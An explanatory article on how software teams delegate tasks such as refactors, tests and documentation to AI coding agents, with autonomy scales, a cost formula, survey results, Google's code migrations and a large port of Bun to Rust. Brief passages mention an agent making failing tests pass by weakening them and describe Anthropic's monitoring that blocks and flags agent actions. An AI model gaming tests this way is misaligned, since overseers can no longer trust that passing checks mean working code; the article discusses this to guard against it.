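# Delegating software tasks to AI agents one task type at a time

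## What is the difference between being helped by an AI agent and handing it a task?

In software work, an AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. A language model alone takes in text and produces text, including code, while an agent can also open and edit files, run commands and react to the results. Organisations that write software with agents rarely hand over all the work at once. They choose certain task types for agents to finish, and people do the rest. A task type is a class of similar changes that can share one rule, such as refactors (changes to the structure of code that don't alter its behaviour), tests or documentation.

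In assisted work, a person directs the AI step by step and is responsible for each step. When a person delegates a task, the AI works from the instruction to the finished change without human steering, though a person may still check the result. The same model can do both within an hour. In Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, contrasted "fully delegating tasks" with "batting the ball back and forth" and called the distinctions "subtle and emerging right now". Anthropic had just sorted people's use of Claude into augmentation, where the AI collaborates with a person (57 percent), and automation, where it performs the task directly (43 percent). Those figures are old and cover every occupation. They also don't show what people did with the answers afterwards. Someone who asks for a finished function in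 one message may still spend the afternoon testing and reworking it.

### One small change, by hand

Suppose an online shop's software has a function (a named piece of code that other code can call) that adds up an order, including tax. The function is named `calc_total`, and forty files call it. Because the name doesn't mention tax, programmers keep adding the tax a second time, and eventually someone files a request to rename the function `total_with_tax`.

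The code lives in a repository, a shared store of every file and the history of its changes. The developer who takes the request makes a branch, a parallel copy where she can change the function and its forty callers without touching the shared version. She saves her edits as commits, which are the entries in the repository's history. Then she opens a pull request, a proposal to merge her branch into the shared code, with a line-by-line comparison of old and new and a note on the reason for the change.

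Opening the pull request starts the automatic checks, meaning anything a machine can run to judge a change. A compiler translates the code into a form the computer can execute, and in many languages it stops with an error if any caller still uses the old name. Python does not look up a name until the line runs, so only a test that runs that line will find the mistake. The test suite is a collection of small programs that run parts of the code and compare the results with what is expected. Many teams also run a security scan.

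Next, a colleague reads the comparison and either asks for changes or approves. This review is a human gate, a point where work stops until a person lets it through. After approval, the developer merges the branch into the shared code. The merge can still break the code if someone else has meanwhile added a forty-first caller under the old name. Each change passes its checks alone, but the two fail together, so it makes sense to run the checks again on the merged version. Finally, deployment puts the new version on the machines that serve customers. A cautious team sends it to a small share of users first and keeps the old version ready.

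A nightly accounting job also looks up the function by its name, which is stored as plain text in a settings file. The compiler does not read settings files, no test covers the job, and the reviewer, after reading thirty nearly identical files, does not think of it, so the job fails that night. Programmers call this an escaped defect, a fault that passes every check and reaches users. Its blast radius, or how much of the system it can damage, is one accounting report. The blast radius would be larger if the checkout page looked up the function the same way, because customers could not buy anything.

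### The same change with help

In the assisted version, the developer works with an agent in her editor. She asks it to list every place the old name occurs. It returns forty-six: the forty files that call the function, some comments, and a separate function in the shipping module with the same name. She looks through the list and tells the agent to leave the shipping module alone. The agent proposes an edit to the first file, and she reads and accepts it. After three or four of these, she lets it do the next ten together and reads them as a batch. A test fails. She passes the error to the agent, finds its suggested fix clumsy, and asks for another.

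By the end, the agent may have typed every changed character, but the developer has still made each decision, in order, and could explain any line to the reviewer. The pull request goes out under her name and passes through the same checks, review, merge and deployment as before. The agent saves her typing and searching, but the work still takes about an hour of her attention because it stops whenever she looks away.

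### The same change as a delegated task

To delegate the rename she writes one instruction and leaves. The instruction has to carry everything that she would otherwise have said along the way: the old name and the new one, the exception for the shipping module, a ban on changing what any test expects, and a statement of what counts as done. The agent then works in its own copy of the repository, in an autonomous loop:

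1. It reads the instruction and searches the code for the old name.
2. It sorts the results into those to change and those to leave, and plans the edits.
3. It edits the files.
4. It runs the compiler and the tests.
5. If something fails, it reads the error, works out a likely cause and goes back to step 3, or to step 1 if the error points to a place that the search missed.
6. When everything passes, it opens a pull request with a summary of what it did.

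A writer in Communications of the ACM tested much the same sequence in 2025, when he had Claude 4 models and their predecessors build a productivity plugin. By "agency" he meant a model's ability to understand the problem as a whole, divide it into manageable tasks, write the solution, run the code and fix any errors. He chose a project whose workspace already contained all the necessary context, including build instructions. This allowed a clean measurement, but it also made the setting easier than the online shop, where nothing in the code marks the settings file as relevant.

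A loop needs stopping conditions, or it may run all night. Ideally, it stops because all checks pass. Otherwise, it stops when it reaches a budget, such as ten rounds, an hour, or a fixed sum for computing. It also makes sense to stop an agent that is making no progress, for instance when the same test has failed three times for the same reason, or one that would have to go beyond its instruction by editing a file it has no permission to change or choosing between two readings of the request. If the agent stops before all checks pass, it hands back the unfinished change with an account of where it got stuck, and a person takes over. The budget matters more as tasks grow. In its January 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic found that Claude's success rate falls as the time a human would need for the task rises.

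A successful result can also be misleading. The loop measures only whether the checks pass, and a failing test can pass because the agent repaired the code or because it weakened the test, which is the reason for the ban in the instruction. More rounds won't find the accounting job either, since none of the checks cover it. The developer in the assisted version might or might not have remembered it when she saw the list of forty-six places.

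### Two things that "autonomy" runs together

People who call an agent autonomous sometimes mean that it did most of the work and sometimes that nobody checked the result. Either can be true without the other. One team's agent can rename the function in all forty files unaided while a reviewer reads every line before the merge. On another team, a developer may steer the agent through each file, then let the pull request merge automatically once the tests pass, with no second reader. Either team could honestly describe its agent as very autonomous or hardly autonomous, depending on which meaning it had in mind.

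*Agent Autonomy Score*, a guide from the consultancy VirtusLab, judges whether a pull request is autonomous only by whether the developer had to steer the agent. If she had to re-prompt it twice before it understood the task, or repair a test before it could go on, the pull request does not count as autonomous, even if it merges automatically. This rule is strict and useful, because it stops a team from presenting a lack of checking as evidence that the agent is capable. It does not address the other half of the question, which is who examined the change before it went live.

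Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, has separate measurements of how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI and how well the company oversees its agents' actions. According to the Indian business daily Mint, a monitoring system examines every agent action on Anthropic's most-used internal platform before it takes effect. In August it analysed more than a billion agent decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system goes over the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50, or one in two thousand, reach a person. Machines therefore do nearly all of this checking. The monitors look for threats and for troubling behaviour that builds up across agents, which is a different job from judging whether a rename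 is correct, and the number of blocked actions doesn't show how many bad ones got through.

If a company gives agents a larger share of the work but keeps the same amount of human checking per change, work piles up for the reviewers. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June 2026 that human code review had become the constraint at Anthropic. The same article attributed 4.5 percent of all public commits on GitHub to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. That is about 2.6 million commits a week, but the count alone doesn't show whether a developer accepted forty edits one at a time or wrote one instruction and left the agent to work.

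### Setting the level function by function

The idea that one system can need several levels of automation predates coding agents. It comes from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, much of it in aviation and process control. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a scale of ten levels, from a human who does everything to a computer that decides and acts without regard to the human. Later scales were shorter. A summary by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, describes one by Endsley and Kiris (1995) with five steps: the human works alone; the system suggests; the system decides and acts with the human's consent; it acts unless the human vetoes; it acts alone. In software, a pull request that waits for approval matches the third step, and one that merges automatically after a day unless somebody objects matches the fourth.

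Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, in effect argued against assigning a whole system a single level of automation. They divided a system's work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and the designer should set each one separately. They proposed judging these choices mainly by their consequences for human performance, and then by the reliability of the automation and the harm a wrong decision or action could do. The choices matter, they argued, because automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". A developer who reviews forty files edited by an agent is doing a different job from one who edits them herself, and may be worse at noticing what is missing.

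For the rename, the answer depends on the stage. Searching for the old name is information acquisition, and an agent can do it alone because a wrong hit does little harm. Sorting real callers from the namesake in the shipping module is analysis, which is still fairly safe to automate because the tests would probably expose a mistake. Choosing the new name is a decision, and a person may want to keep it because every programmer in the company will have to use that name. Editing the files and deploying the change are both action, but an edit on a branch is much easier to undo than a release to customers.

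Parasuraman et al. divide a job by stage. Delegation by task type applies the same principle to whole jobs, so a company might delegate refactors but keep new features for people. I think any team would need both divisions in practice, because even a refactor has some stages that call for a person.

### Epoch AI's six levels

A more recent scale rates tasks one at a time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, published it for AI research in June 2026 in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*. The paper is modelled on O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American occupations down into tasks. O\*NET's own entries were far too broad, so the researchers listed more than sixty tasks of their own and rated each from 0 to 5 by how much they thought current AI automates it. Anthropic has adopted the scale and writes the levels as AL0 to AL5. The right-hand column below applies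 them to the rename.

| Level | Definition | The rename at this level |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | AI plays no part | The developer makes every edit herself |
| AL1 | Marginal: handy now and then for a lookup, ideas or polishing text, with no change in how the work gets done or who does it | She asks a chatbot to suggest a clearer name |
| AL2 | Assists: speeds up or improves parts of the task, while the human mostly drives and reviews everything | The AI drafts edits for some of the files; she does the rest and reads every line |
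| AL3 | Collaborates: does large portions under close human direction, while the human makes the decisions and joins the pieces | The agent edits the files in batches as she directs; she settles the doubtful cases |
| AL4 | Leads: completes most of the task from a high-level prompt, while a human supervises, corrects course and approves the result | She writes one instruction, steps in if necessary and approves the pull request |
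| AL5 | Autonomous: works end to end with no human in the loop | An agent notices the misleading name, changes it, tests the change and deploys it |

The assisted rename falls at AL2 or AL3, depending on how large the batches get. The delegated one belongs at AL4, but AL4 also includes tasks where the human can correct the agent's course midway, so a figure for work at AL4 probably overstates full delegation. The boundary of the top level, AL5, is also unclear. Epoch AI's wording allows "little or no human involvement", whereas in Mint's account the system identifies the problem itself and carries the solution through to deployment. A rename that a person requested and that was then merged and deployed untouched would arguably qualify under Epoch AI's wording but not under Mint's.

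The scale also combines the agent's share of the work and the amount of human checking into one number, so it can't represent an agent that does little and goes unchecked. Epoch AI calls the ratings "quite subjective" and invites better methods. Perhaps the most useful part for a software team is the researchers' rule for listing tasks: they split a task wherever its parts would plausibly become automated at very different times. Under that rule, "refactoring" would need more than one entry, because few people would hand over a rename across forty files and the untangling of a payment system in the same year.

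Everyday usage is looser than any of these definitions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes the company as "delegating a growing share of AI development" to AI systems, which could mean either close collaboration or work that nobody steered. AI now takes part in most of the software work at companies like Anthropic, where Mint reported that more than 90 percent of AI research and development was at AL3 or above in August 2026. Only 26 percent had reached AL4 and none had reached AL5, so the work people hand over completely is a far smaller share than the work AI takes part in.

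## Which task types do organisations hand over first, and why those?

Tests, documentation, small refactors and repetitive code are usually the first tasks a software team lets agents finish alone. Design work, deployment and requests that nobody has thought through tend to stay with people. Five conditions explain much of this order: a machine can check the result, someone can write the request down completely, the team can undo the change, a mistake would affect little of the system, and the task comes back often enough to justify the effort of setting up an agent. Few tasks meet all five, so a team needs a way to weigh them against each other.

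### What makes a task suitable

Suppose the online shop wants to translate its tax calculation from one programming language into another. A machine can check the result because the old version still runs, so the team can feed both versions the same ten thousand past orders and compare the totals. Rewording the message that customers see when a payment fails is a much smaller job, but a test can confirm only that the message appears, not that customers will understand it. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), calls the ease of checking a result verifiability. It puts mathematical proofs at the easy end, where the delegator hardly needs to trust the agent, and open-ended research at the other, where the delegator needs either a trustworthy agent or a lot of expensive human labour.

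A request is complete when the instruction is enough to tell a right result from a wrong one. "Replace the old date library with the new one and keep every output identical" meets this standard. "Make the checkout less confusing" doesn't, because two designers could look at the same page and disagree about whether it was finished. For highly subjective tasks, such as designing a logo, Tomašev and colleagues expect a person to supply the preferences and go back and forth with the agent. A request can also look complete when it isn't. The request to rename the tax function seemed complete until the nightly accounting job turned out to depend on the old name.

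If an agent writes a bad test, the team can delete it and lose only some time. But reverting the code won't restore customer accounts that an agent's script erased, or recall an email the agent sent to every customer. Many developers seem wary of using AI for work near the live system. Atlassian's *How AI is changing developer workflows* cites a 2025 Stack Overflow survey in which 76 percent of respondents did not plan to use AI for deployment and monitoring.

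A change that is easy to undo can still do wide damage before it is undone. One command restores yesterday's prices, but a few thousand customers may already have ordered at the wrong ones. A change to a sales chart that only the warehouse team opens has a small blast radius, while a one-line edit to the login code has a large one because every part of the shop depends on that code. The length of a change is therefore a poor guide to its risk.

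Somebody also has to write standing instructions, give the agent access to the right tools, and often add checks that the team never needed while people did the work. This set-up is soon worth the effort for updating outside libraries, which happens every week or two. It may never be worth it for moving the shop to a new kind of database, which happens perhaps once in ten years, although a one-off job can still qualify if it consists of several hundred similar edits.

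### The cost of delegating, in minutes

A team can put most of this into one sum. Delegation pays when

S + R + (1 − p)D + qL < D

where, with all times in minutes,

- D is the time to do the task oneself,
- S is the time to specify it for the agent,
- R is the time to review the result,
- p is the chance that the result is usable,
- q is the added chance of an escaped defect, over and above the chance when a person does the work,
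- L is the cost of such a defect.

The term (1 − p)D accounts for the developer having to do the job by hand when the result is unusable. Moving it to the other side gives S + R + qL < pD, which is perhaps easier to read. The time she is sure to spend plus the expected damage must be less than the expected time saved. Machine checks mostly lower R and q. A complete specification raises p, though writing it adds to S. L stays low when mistakes are easy to undo and affect little else.

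In this example, which uses illustrative numbers, two tasks would each take a developer 60 minutes by hand. The first is a routine refactor with S = 5, R = 10, p = 0.85, q = 0.01 and L = 300. The total for delegating it is 5 + 10 + 9 + 3 = 27 minutes, so she should delegate. The second is a vaguely specified feature with S = 20, R = 30, p = 0.5, q = 0.05 and L = 600. Its total is 20 + 30 + 30 + 30 = 110 minutes, so she should do it herself. The table varies one number at a time.

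| Variable | Refactor: value | Refactor: delegation stops paying at | Feature: value | Feature: total cost if this variable were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 5 | 38 | 20 | 90 (S = 0) |
| R | 10 | 43 | 30 | 80 (R = 0) |
| p | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 80 (p = 1) |
| q | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 80 (q = 0) |
| L | 300 | 3,600 | 600 | 80 (L = 0) |

Delegating refactors would still save time even if the agent botched two in three. Review time, R, is more likely to erase the saving. If a developer spends one minute reviewing each of forty files, R is 40 minutes and her saving shrinks from 33 minutes to three. The decision to delegate a refactor therefore depends mainly on R, which is low only because the compiler and the tests do most of the checking.

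No single improvement would make the feature worth delegating. Even if the agent always returned something usable, delegating would still take her 80 minutes, with 50 for specifying and reading and 30 for expected damage. The vague request raises S, R and q and lowers p. If she has already settled what the feature should do, as she would have to before building it by hand, the figures might be S = 10, R = 15, p = 0.8 and q = 0.02. The total is then 49 minutes, which makes the feature just worth delegating.

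Recurrence matters because the team can spread the set-up time over every task of the same type. If set-up takes eight hours and each delegated refactor saves 33 minutes, the team recovers that time after fifteen refactors. Delegating very short jobs saves no time, however often they recur. If a refactor took only ten minutes by hand, spending five minutes specifying it and ten reviewing it would take longer than doing the work.

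Two published models use similar sums and show effects that are hard to see in this one. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) compares an agent with a chat assistant by adding up time, friction and the expected cost of failure. A high cost of failure can favour the agent in that comparison if the agent is more reliable. The same is true of the sum above, where L counts against delegation only while q is positive. If agents ever let through fewer defects than people do, the riskiest tasks would be among the best to delegate.

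*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) uses separate figures for the worker's loss from a failure and the institution's. The gap between them can reverse the decision. Suppose the refactor touches payment code and L is 6,000 minutes, most of it borne by the support and finance teams. The company's total for delegating is 84 minutes, so it should refuse. A developer who bears only a tenth of that loss gets a total of 30 minutes and delegates. This is a good reason for an organisation to set rules by task type instead of leaving each choice to whoever picks up the request.

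### What developers hand over in practice

Nobody in the studies below did this calculation, but their choices mostly resemble its results. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 experienced developers use agents for 45 minutes each on tasks of their own choosing, and surveyed 99 others between August and October 2025. They then counted how many respondents' written answers described each kind of task as suitable or unsuitable for agents.

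| Task | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 |
| Scaffolding and boilerplate (standard code that every project needs) | 25 | 0 |
| Documentation | 20 | 0 |
| Tests | 19 | 2 |
| Refactoring, general | 18 | 3 |
| Refactoring, simple | 14 | 0 |
| Refactoring, complex or architectural | 1 | 4 |
| Debugging, simple | 12 | 3 |
| Debugging, general | 12 | 8 |
| Integrating with existing or legacy code | 3 | 17 |
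| Business logic and domain knowledge | 2 | 15 |
| High-stakes or privacy-sensitive work | 0 | 8 |
| Vague or open-ended tasks | 0 | 7 |

The rows for refactoring matter most for anyone writing a delegation rule. Opinion was 14 to 0 in favour for easier refactors but 4 to 1 against for harder ones. This supports giving refactoring more than one entry, as Epoch AI's rule for listing tasks would. Debugging divides in a similar way. One respondent found an agent highly effective when he could point it to a specific failing test, which serves as both a complete request and an automatic check.

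These are counts of mentions in free text, and some are very small. The researchers deliberately chose people likely to favour the tools, recruiting them from GitHub projects related to AI, and only 6 percent of those contacted replied. Developers also may not delegate a task even if they call it suitable. The observed developers gave their agents a median of 1.8 steps per prompt, and two whose plans had about seventy steps never let the agent carry out more than six at a time. No survey respondent thought agents were fit for completely autonomous operation.

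Large tasks can also be delegated successfully. One developer moved a project to React, a widely used library for building web pages, in three days instead of the two weeks he would have expected, and said his team had probably not caught a single bug since. Huang and colleagues suspect that it worked because React is so common and because earlier code had laid out the structure.

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports on an August 2025 survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers, and on interviews with 53 of them. They tended to delegate work that was self-contained, was easy to verify, or did not need good code, such as throwaway debugging scripts. One praised Claude for everything where "validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort", which nearly restates the inequality above. Another didn't use Claude for anything that would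 take less than ten minutes. A third complained of a "cold start problem" because he knew so much about his team's code that explaining it would take longer than doing the job, so S was too high. More than half of the staff said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work.

Anthropic's staff also liked to hand over simple tasks in areas they knew little about, which fits the sum less well. An engineer who seldom uses Git, the system that stores a repository's history, saves a lot of time because their D is large, but they are also a poor judge of the result. A security engineer at the company described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way", meaning a mistake that only an experienced person would recognise. Knowing little about an area raises both the apparent saving and q, and a developer notices the saving first.

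Saving time is not the only reason people delegate some tasks and keep others. Anthropic's staff delegated tasks that bored them, and said they would not have enjoyed doing 44 percent of their Claude-assisted work themselves. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 users of coding agents why they sometimes work without one. Doing the task themselves would be faster or easier, said 59 percent, and 38 percent said that guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the task. But 51 percent wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill, which a calculation of time saved leaves out. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, a study of 448 Microsoft developers, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) found that developers were least willing to accept AI autonomy in design, in work that involves other people, and in work they see as part of who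 they are. Developers may therefore resist delegating such work even if agents do it cheaply and well.

JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools, surveyed a much broader group of 24,534 developers between April and June 2025 for *The State of Developer Ecosystem 2025* (2025). The five activities they were most likely to delegate were writing boilerplate, searching the internet for information, converting code to other languages, writing comments or documentation, and summarising recent changes. Searching and summarising don't alter the code, so mistakes in them do almost no direct damage. Developers preferred to keep creative and complex work, such as debugging and designing application logic. By contrast, 55 percent of Anthropic's staff were using Claude for debugging every day by that August, though daily use doesn't necessarily mean they had handed the job over.

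Lists like these go out of date quickly. By mid-2026, professional developers were telling JetBrains that agents fully wrote about 47 percent of their code (*How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?*, 2026). Still, 63 percent of respondents to a Stack Overflow survey rarely or never let agents complete tasks on their own, according to SecurityBrief's *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (2026).

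### Does the order still hold in 2026?

Developers leave the largest share of the work to AI when writing comments, documentation and tests, according to SlashData's *AI in the Developer Workflow*, part of a survey that SlashData says reached more than 11,500 people in 95 countries. Editing existing code ranked last among the popular uses, with only 40 percent of those who used AI for it letting the AI do most of the work. SlashData's analysts attribute this to limited context, a tendency to change too much, and unpredictability, which they think more context will not fix.

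The evidence on refactoring is mixed. In Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), 72 percent of developers used AI to refactor or optimise existing code, but only 43 percent found it very or extremely effective for this, compared with 74 percent for documentation. Sonar sells code-checking software and has something to gain from such doubts, but SlashData also counts refactoring among AI's weak spots. The enthusiasts in Huang's survey, however, were mostly happy with AI for refactoring.

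The survey results probably differ because "refactoring" covers different work in each. For *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026) asked 171 agent users who should do each of 19 activities. For mechanical refactors, clean-up and fixes, 78 percent chose mainly or only the agent, while 74 percent chose mainly or only the human for deciding when and why to refactor. Sonar's wording combines refactoring with optimising, which takes much more judgement than moving a function from one file to another. The agent's highest score, 84 percent, was for throwaway prototypes, where a mistake matters little because nobody keeps the code.

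The three researchers recruited through their own networks and LinkedIn and do not claim that their sample is representative. They also surveyed 69 people who rarely or never use coding agents, and only 40 percent would give mechanical refactors to one. Experience may teach people which tasks are safe to hand over, or the people who now use agents may be those who trusted them from the start. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

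Wu and colleagues report the result that is hardest to reconcile with delegation by task type. Their respondents rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). The activities ranked in the familiar order, with 53 percent of respondents giving a 4 or 5 for testing, 51 percent for documentation, 39 percent for security and compliance, and 34 percent for planning. But differences between activities explained only 2.1 percent of the variation in the ratings, while differences between developers explained 27.6 percent. Even for testing, 12 percent supervised the agent closely and 13 percent let it plan independently.

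Part of this may come from broad labels. "Testing" covers both a check on a date format and a check on a payment system, and the model could not attribute about 70 percent of the variation to either source. But the gap is too wide for broad labels alone to explain, and it suggests that in many teams whoever picks up a task decides how much of it the agent does. This seems a better argument for shared rules than for dropping task types and certifying people instead, because the harm from a defect in the payment code doesn't depend on how relaxed the developer was. None of these surveys asked organisations about their rules, so they show how individuals choose and are only indirect evidence of what a company would decide.

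### Easy to check, or worth doing?

A critic could object that choosing tasks this way favours convenient ones, because the sum leaves out what a task is worth to the business. A team that follows it might spend a year improving its documentation while the features that customers want are delayed.

Some evidence supports this. SlashData's analysts point out that the tasks developers are least willing to leave to AI, such as editing, refactoring and integrating existing systems, are central to professional software work. Anthropic staff estimated that 27 percent of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened without it, and the company classed 8.6 percent of Claude Code tasks as fixes for "papercuts", small annoyances that people would normally put off.

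Delegating work that nobody would otherwise have done saves no developer time, so the calculation is different. Let V be the value of the finished task, in minutes of a developer's time, and suppose the developer drops the task if the agent fails. Delegation is then worthwhile when pV > S + R + qL. With the illustrative refactor's numbers, V must exceed about 21 minutes, whereas doing the same job by hand is worthwhile only if V exceeds 60. Agents therefore make some minor improvements worthwhile that would not be worth doing by hand. But each one still takes fifteen minutes of the developer's day to specify and review, so a manager who records it as 33 minutes saved is counting added work as a saving. Enough of these tasks will leave reviewers with less time for more important changes.

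Documentation is an odd case because it is hard to check, and a compiler can't detect that a paragraph is out of date. SlashData's analysts think developers hand documentation over because they are glad to be rid of it and because the consequences of errors are less immediately visible. Those consequences can still be serious, for instance when someone follows a wrong instruction for restoring a backup. Atlassian's research adds that agents now read pages written for people, so an error may also mislead the next agent. Teams are probably delegating documentation because its errors are easy to forgive, and they may be setting L too low.

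Use of agents has moved towards more valuable work. Over the six months before Anthropic's study, new features rose from 14 to 37 percent of its staff's Claude Code use, and design and planning rose from 1 to 10 percent. These figures include work that a person steered closely, so they don't prove that staff delegated whole features, but they make it hard to argue that agents are still confined to chores.

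Starting with checkable work can also make later tasks easier to delegate. Each sound test that an agent adds lowers R and q for later changes to the same code, including changes to features. To use this deliberately, a team can rank its waiting tasks by value and then identify which variable prevents it from delegating the most valuable ones. For legacy code, the obstacle is often that no tests exist, so writing them is the task to hand over first, provided somebody checks that they test the right things.

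## How do the loops for refactors, tests and documentation work?

An autonomous loop needs something to check its result against. For a refactor, the team can use the existing tests, because the code should still behave as it did before. A new test has no such reference, so the loop needs another way to tell whether the test is useful. For documentation, a machine can run the examples and follow the links, but it mostly can't tell whether the explanation is true.

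### Refactors and migrations

Suppose one of the online shop's tests calls `total_with_tax` with prices of 10 and 30 and a tax rate of 25 percent, and expects 50. Someone may have written that test years ago for another purpose, but it can check any refactor of the function, because the answer should still be 50, so nobody has to describe the right behaviour again. The same is true of many migrations, in which a team moves code to a new library, language or data format and doesn't want users to notice.

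Google has published two detailed accounts of such work. Its advertising business identifies users, campaigns and so on by number, and it originally stored these IDs as 32-bit integers, which can't exceed 2,147,483,647. As the numbers grew, the company had to widen them to 64 bits. The IDs turn up in tens of thousands of places, and developers who had earlier migrated a single one by hand needed about two years. Ziftci, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google*, describe a system that runs every night and does most of the editing:

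1. A developer names an ID. An index of Google's code finds every place that refers to it, then every place that refers to those, up to five steps away.
2. Simple rules sort the places into those that certainly need a change, those that certainly don't, and those that might. Whatever the rules can't sort goes to a developer.
3. The model receives a whole file, the suspect line numbers and a short prompt, and makes three attempts at the edit.
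4. Automatic checks throw out bad attempts, the cheapest check first. They test whether the model returned anything, whether it changed more than the spacing, whether the file still parses, whether the model on a second look agrees that the change was necessary, whether the code builds, and whether the tests pass.
5. One of the successful attempts goes forward, picked at random. If there is none, a developer edits the file by hand.
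6. A developer looks through the edited files, corrects them where necessary, and sends them in separate changes to the people who own the code.

*How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general toolkit that also returns build and test errors to the model and asks it to fix them. Strictly speaking, neither system is an agent, because ordinary code fixes the order of the steps and the model carries out only some of them. Nikolov and colleagues found that letting a model plan the work was often unnecessary and made the system more complicated. That seems sensible for a task repeated thousands of times, since the plan hardly varies.

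| Migration at Google | Size | The model's contribution | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit to 64-bit IDs | 39 IDs, 595 changes | 69.46% of edited characters | About half saved, by the developers' estimate |
| JUnit 3 to JUnit 4 (versions of a library for writing tests) | 5,359 files, over 149,000 lines | About 87% of its code went in unaltered | Three months in all |
| Joda time to Java's own time library | Thousands of places, unfinished at publication | No share given | About 89% saved on small groups of files, by technical leads' estimate |

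Ziftci and colleagues also report that the model generated 74.45 percent of the ID changes, but developers edited the files further in about half of those. Only 36 percent of all changes contained nothing but the model's edits, and people still inspected every one. Nikolov and colleagues instead describe 80 percent of code modifications in the ID work as "fully AI-authored", and add that in most cases a person had to revert something the model had done wrongly or needlessly.

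The estimate of time saved is even less reliable. Three developers ran the ID migrations over twelve months and compared them from memory with earlier manual ones. Nobody tracked their hours, there was no control group, and the developers had helped shape the system by giving feedback on it. The share of characters the model typed also suggests a saving, but characters are a poor measure of effort, since finding one wrong number in a tax rule can take longer than making many routine edits.

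Splitting the work into many small changes helps the reviewers more than it helps the model. The 595 changes went to 306 reviewers in 149 teams, who could each judge the part they knew. Even so, human review limited the pace of the JUnit migration, and the team deliberately capped how many changes it generated each week.

### Where "same behaviour as before" stops being checkable

Ziftci and colleagues illustrate one easily missed mistake with an invented toy shop. A function reads the first bit of a toy's ID to check whether the toy is new. In a 32-bit ID that is bit 31, but after the migration to 64-bit IDs the function should read bit 63. The code still compiles with the old number, and a text search for the ID's name does not pick out the 31 as something to change. Tests that use only small IDs do little to catch this kind of mistake, so Google also uses the prompt to tell the model to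 include IDs above ten billion in the tests.

That is good practice, but it weakens the comparison. If the same model edits a test and the code in one change, the test might share the code's mistake, so it is no longer independent evidence about the refactor. The code's owners then have to check more than whether the tests passed. For the two largest IDs, Google also released the changes slowly and watched for problems, a step that the system did nothing to automate.

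The JUnit migration is harder to check than it looks because it changes the tests themselves. JUnit 4 runs only methods marked `@Test`. If the model omitted the marker from one of thirty methods, the file would still build and the other twenty-nine tests would pass, so the suite would lose a test without any error. Google's prompt includes an instruction to add the marker. A loop can also easily detect a lost test by counting how many tests run before and after the migration.

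Removing old code raises a similar problem. Google tests new features behind switches in the code, called flags, and has to delete thousands of them once the experiments end. Some tests should be deleted with the flag because they check a situation that can no longer arise. Nikolov and colleagues found this the hardest part, since one test may cover several flags. A loop that is banned from deleting tests could never finish the job, but lifting the ban would let it delete any test that fails.

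Ordinary gaps in a test suite, like the one that hid the shop's accounting job, matter too. Tests seldom detect a slower page or a program that now needs twice the memory unless someone has written a test for it.

### Porting Bun in eleven days

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner had Claude translate all of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, from the programming language Zig, in which he had originally written it, to Rust. He chose Rust because its compiler rejects many memory mistakes that had been crashing Bun. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) is his account of the job. It is unusually candid, but it is a company's report about its own product, since Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a version of Claude that was not yet public.

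Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig in 1,448 files. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to write each pattern in the Zig code in Rust, and had the result written up as a porting guide. A separate run determined how long each piece of data has to stay in memory. He then tried the method on three files before applying it to the rest.

The work used about 50 workflows, each a scripted loop that divided tasks among up to about 64 copies of Claude at a time. For every file, one copy wrote the Rust version, two others looked for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, and were prompted to assume that the code was wrong. They caught some serious mistakes this way, including one where the new code compiled but freed memory that another library was still using, and would later have freed it again.

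Nothing ran at this stage. The next workflows took their tasks from the compiler's list of about 16,000 errors, then from the crashes of each Bun command, then from the failing tests. Two days after the first full run on Bun's build servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. On May 14, the eleventh day, every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, and Sumner merged about a million lines. He puts the cost at about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices and estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

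The port depended on Bun's tests, which happened to be written in TypeScript and so work regardless of the language Bun itself is written in. On one Linux system, 60,624 tests make nearly 1.4 million comparisons, and Sumner reports that no tests were skipped or deleted. He also checked by hand that they were running. If the tests had been in Zig, Claude would have had to translate them along with the program, and passing them would have been much weaker evidence that the port worked.

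Even so, users and developers found 19 regressions, things that used to work but no longer did. Sumner says the team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig's `assert` always runs the expression inside it, while Rust's `debug_assert!` removes the expression from release builds, the version users receive. In one place, that expression also added a file to the list that the development server watches for changes, so the feature worked in debug builds but broke in some projects in release builds.

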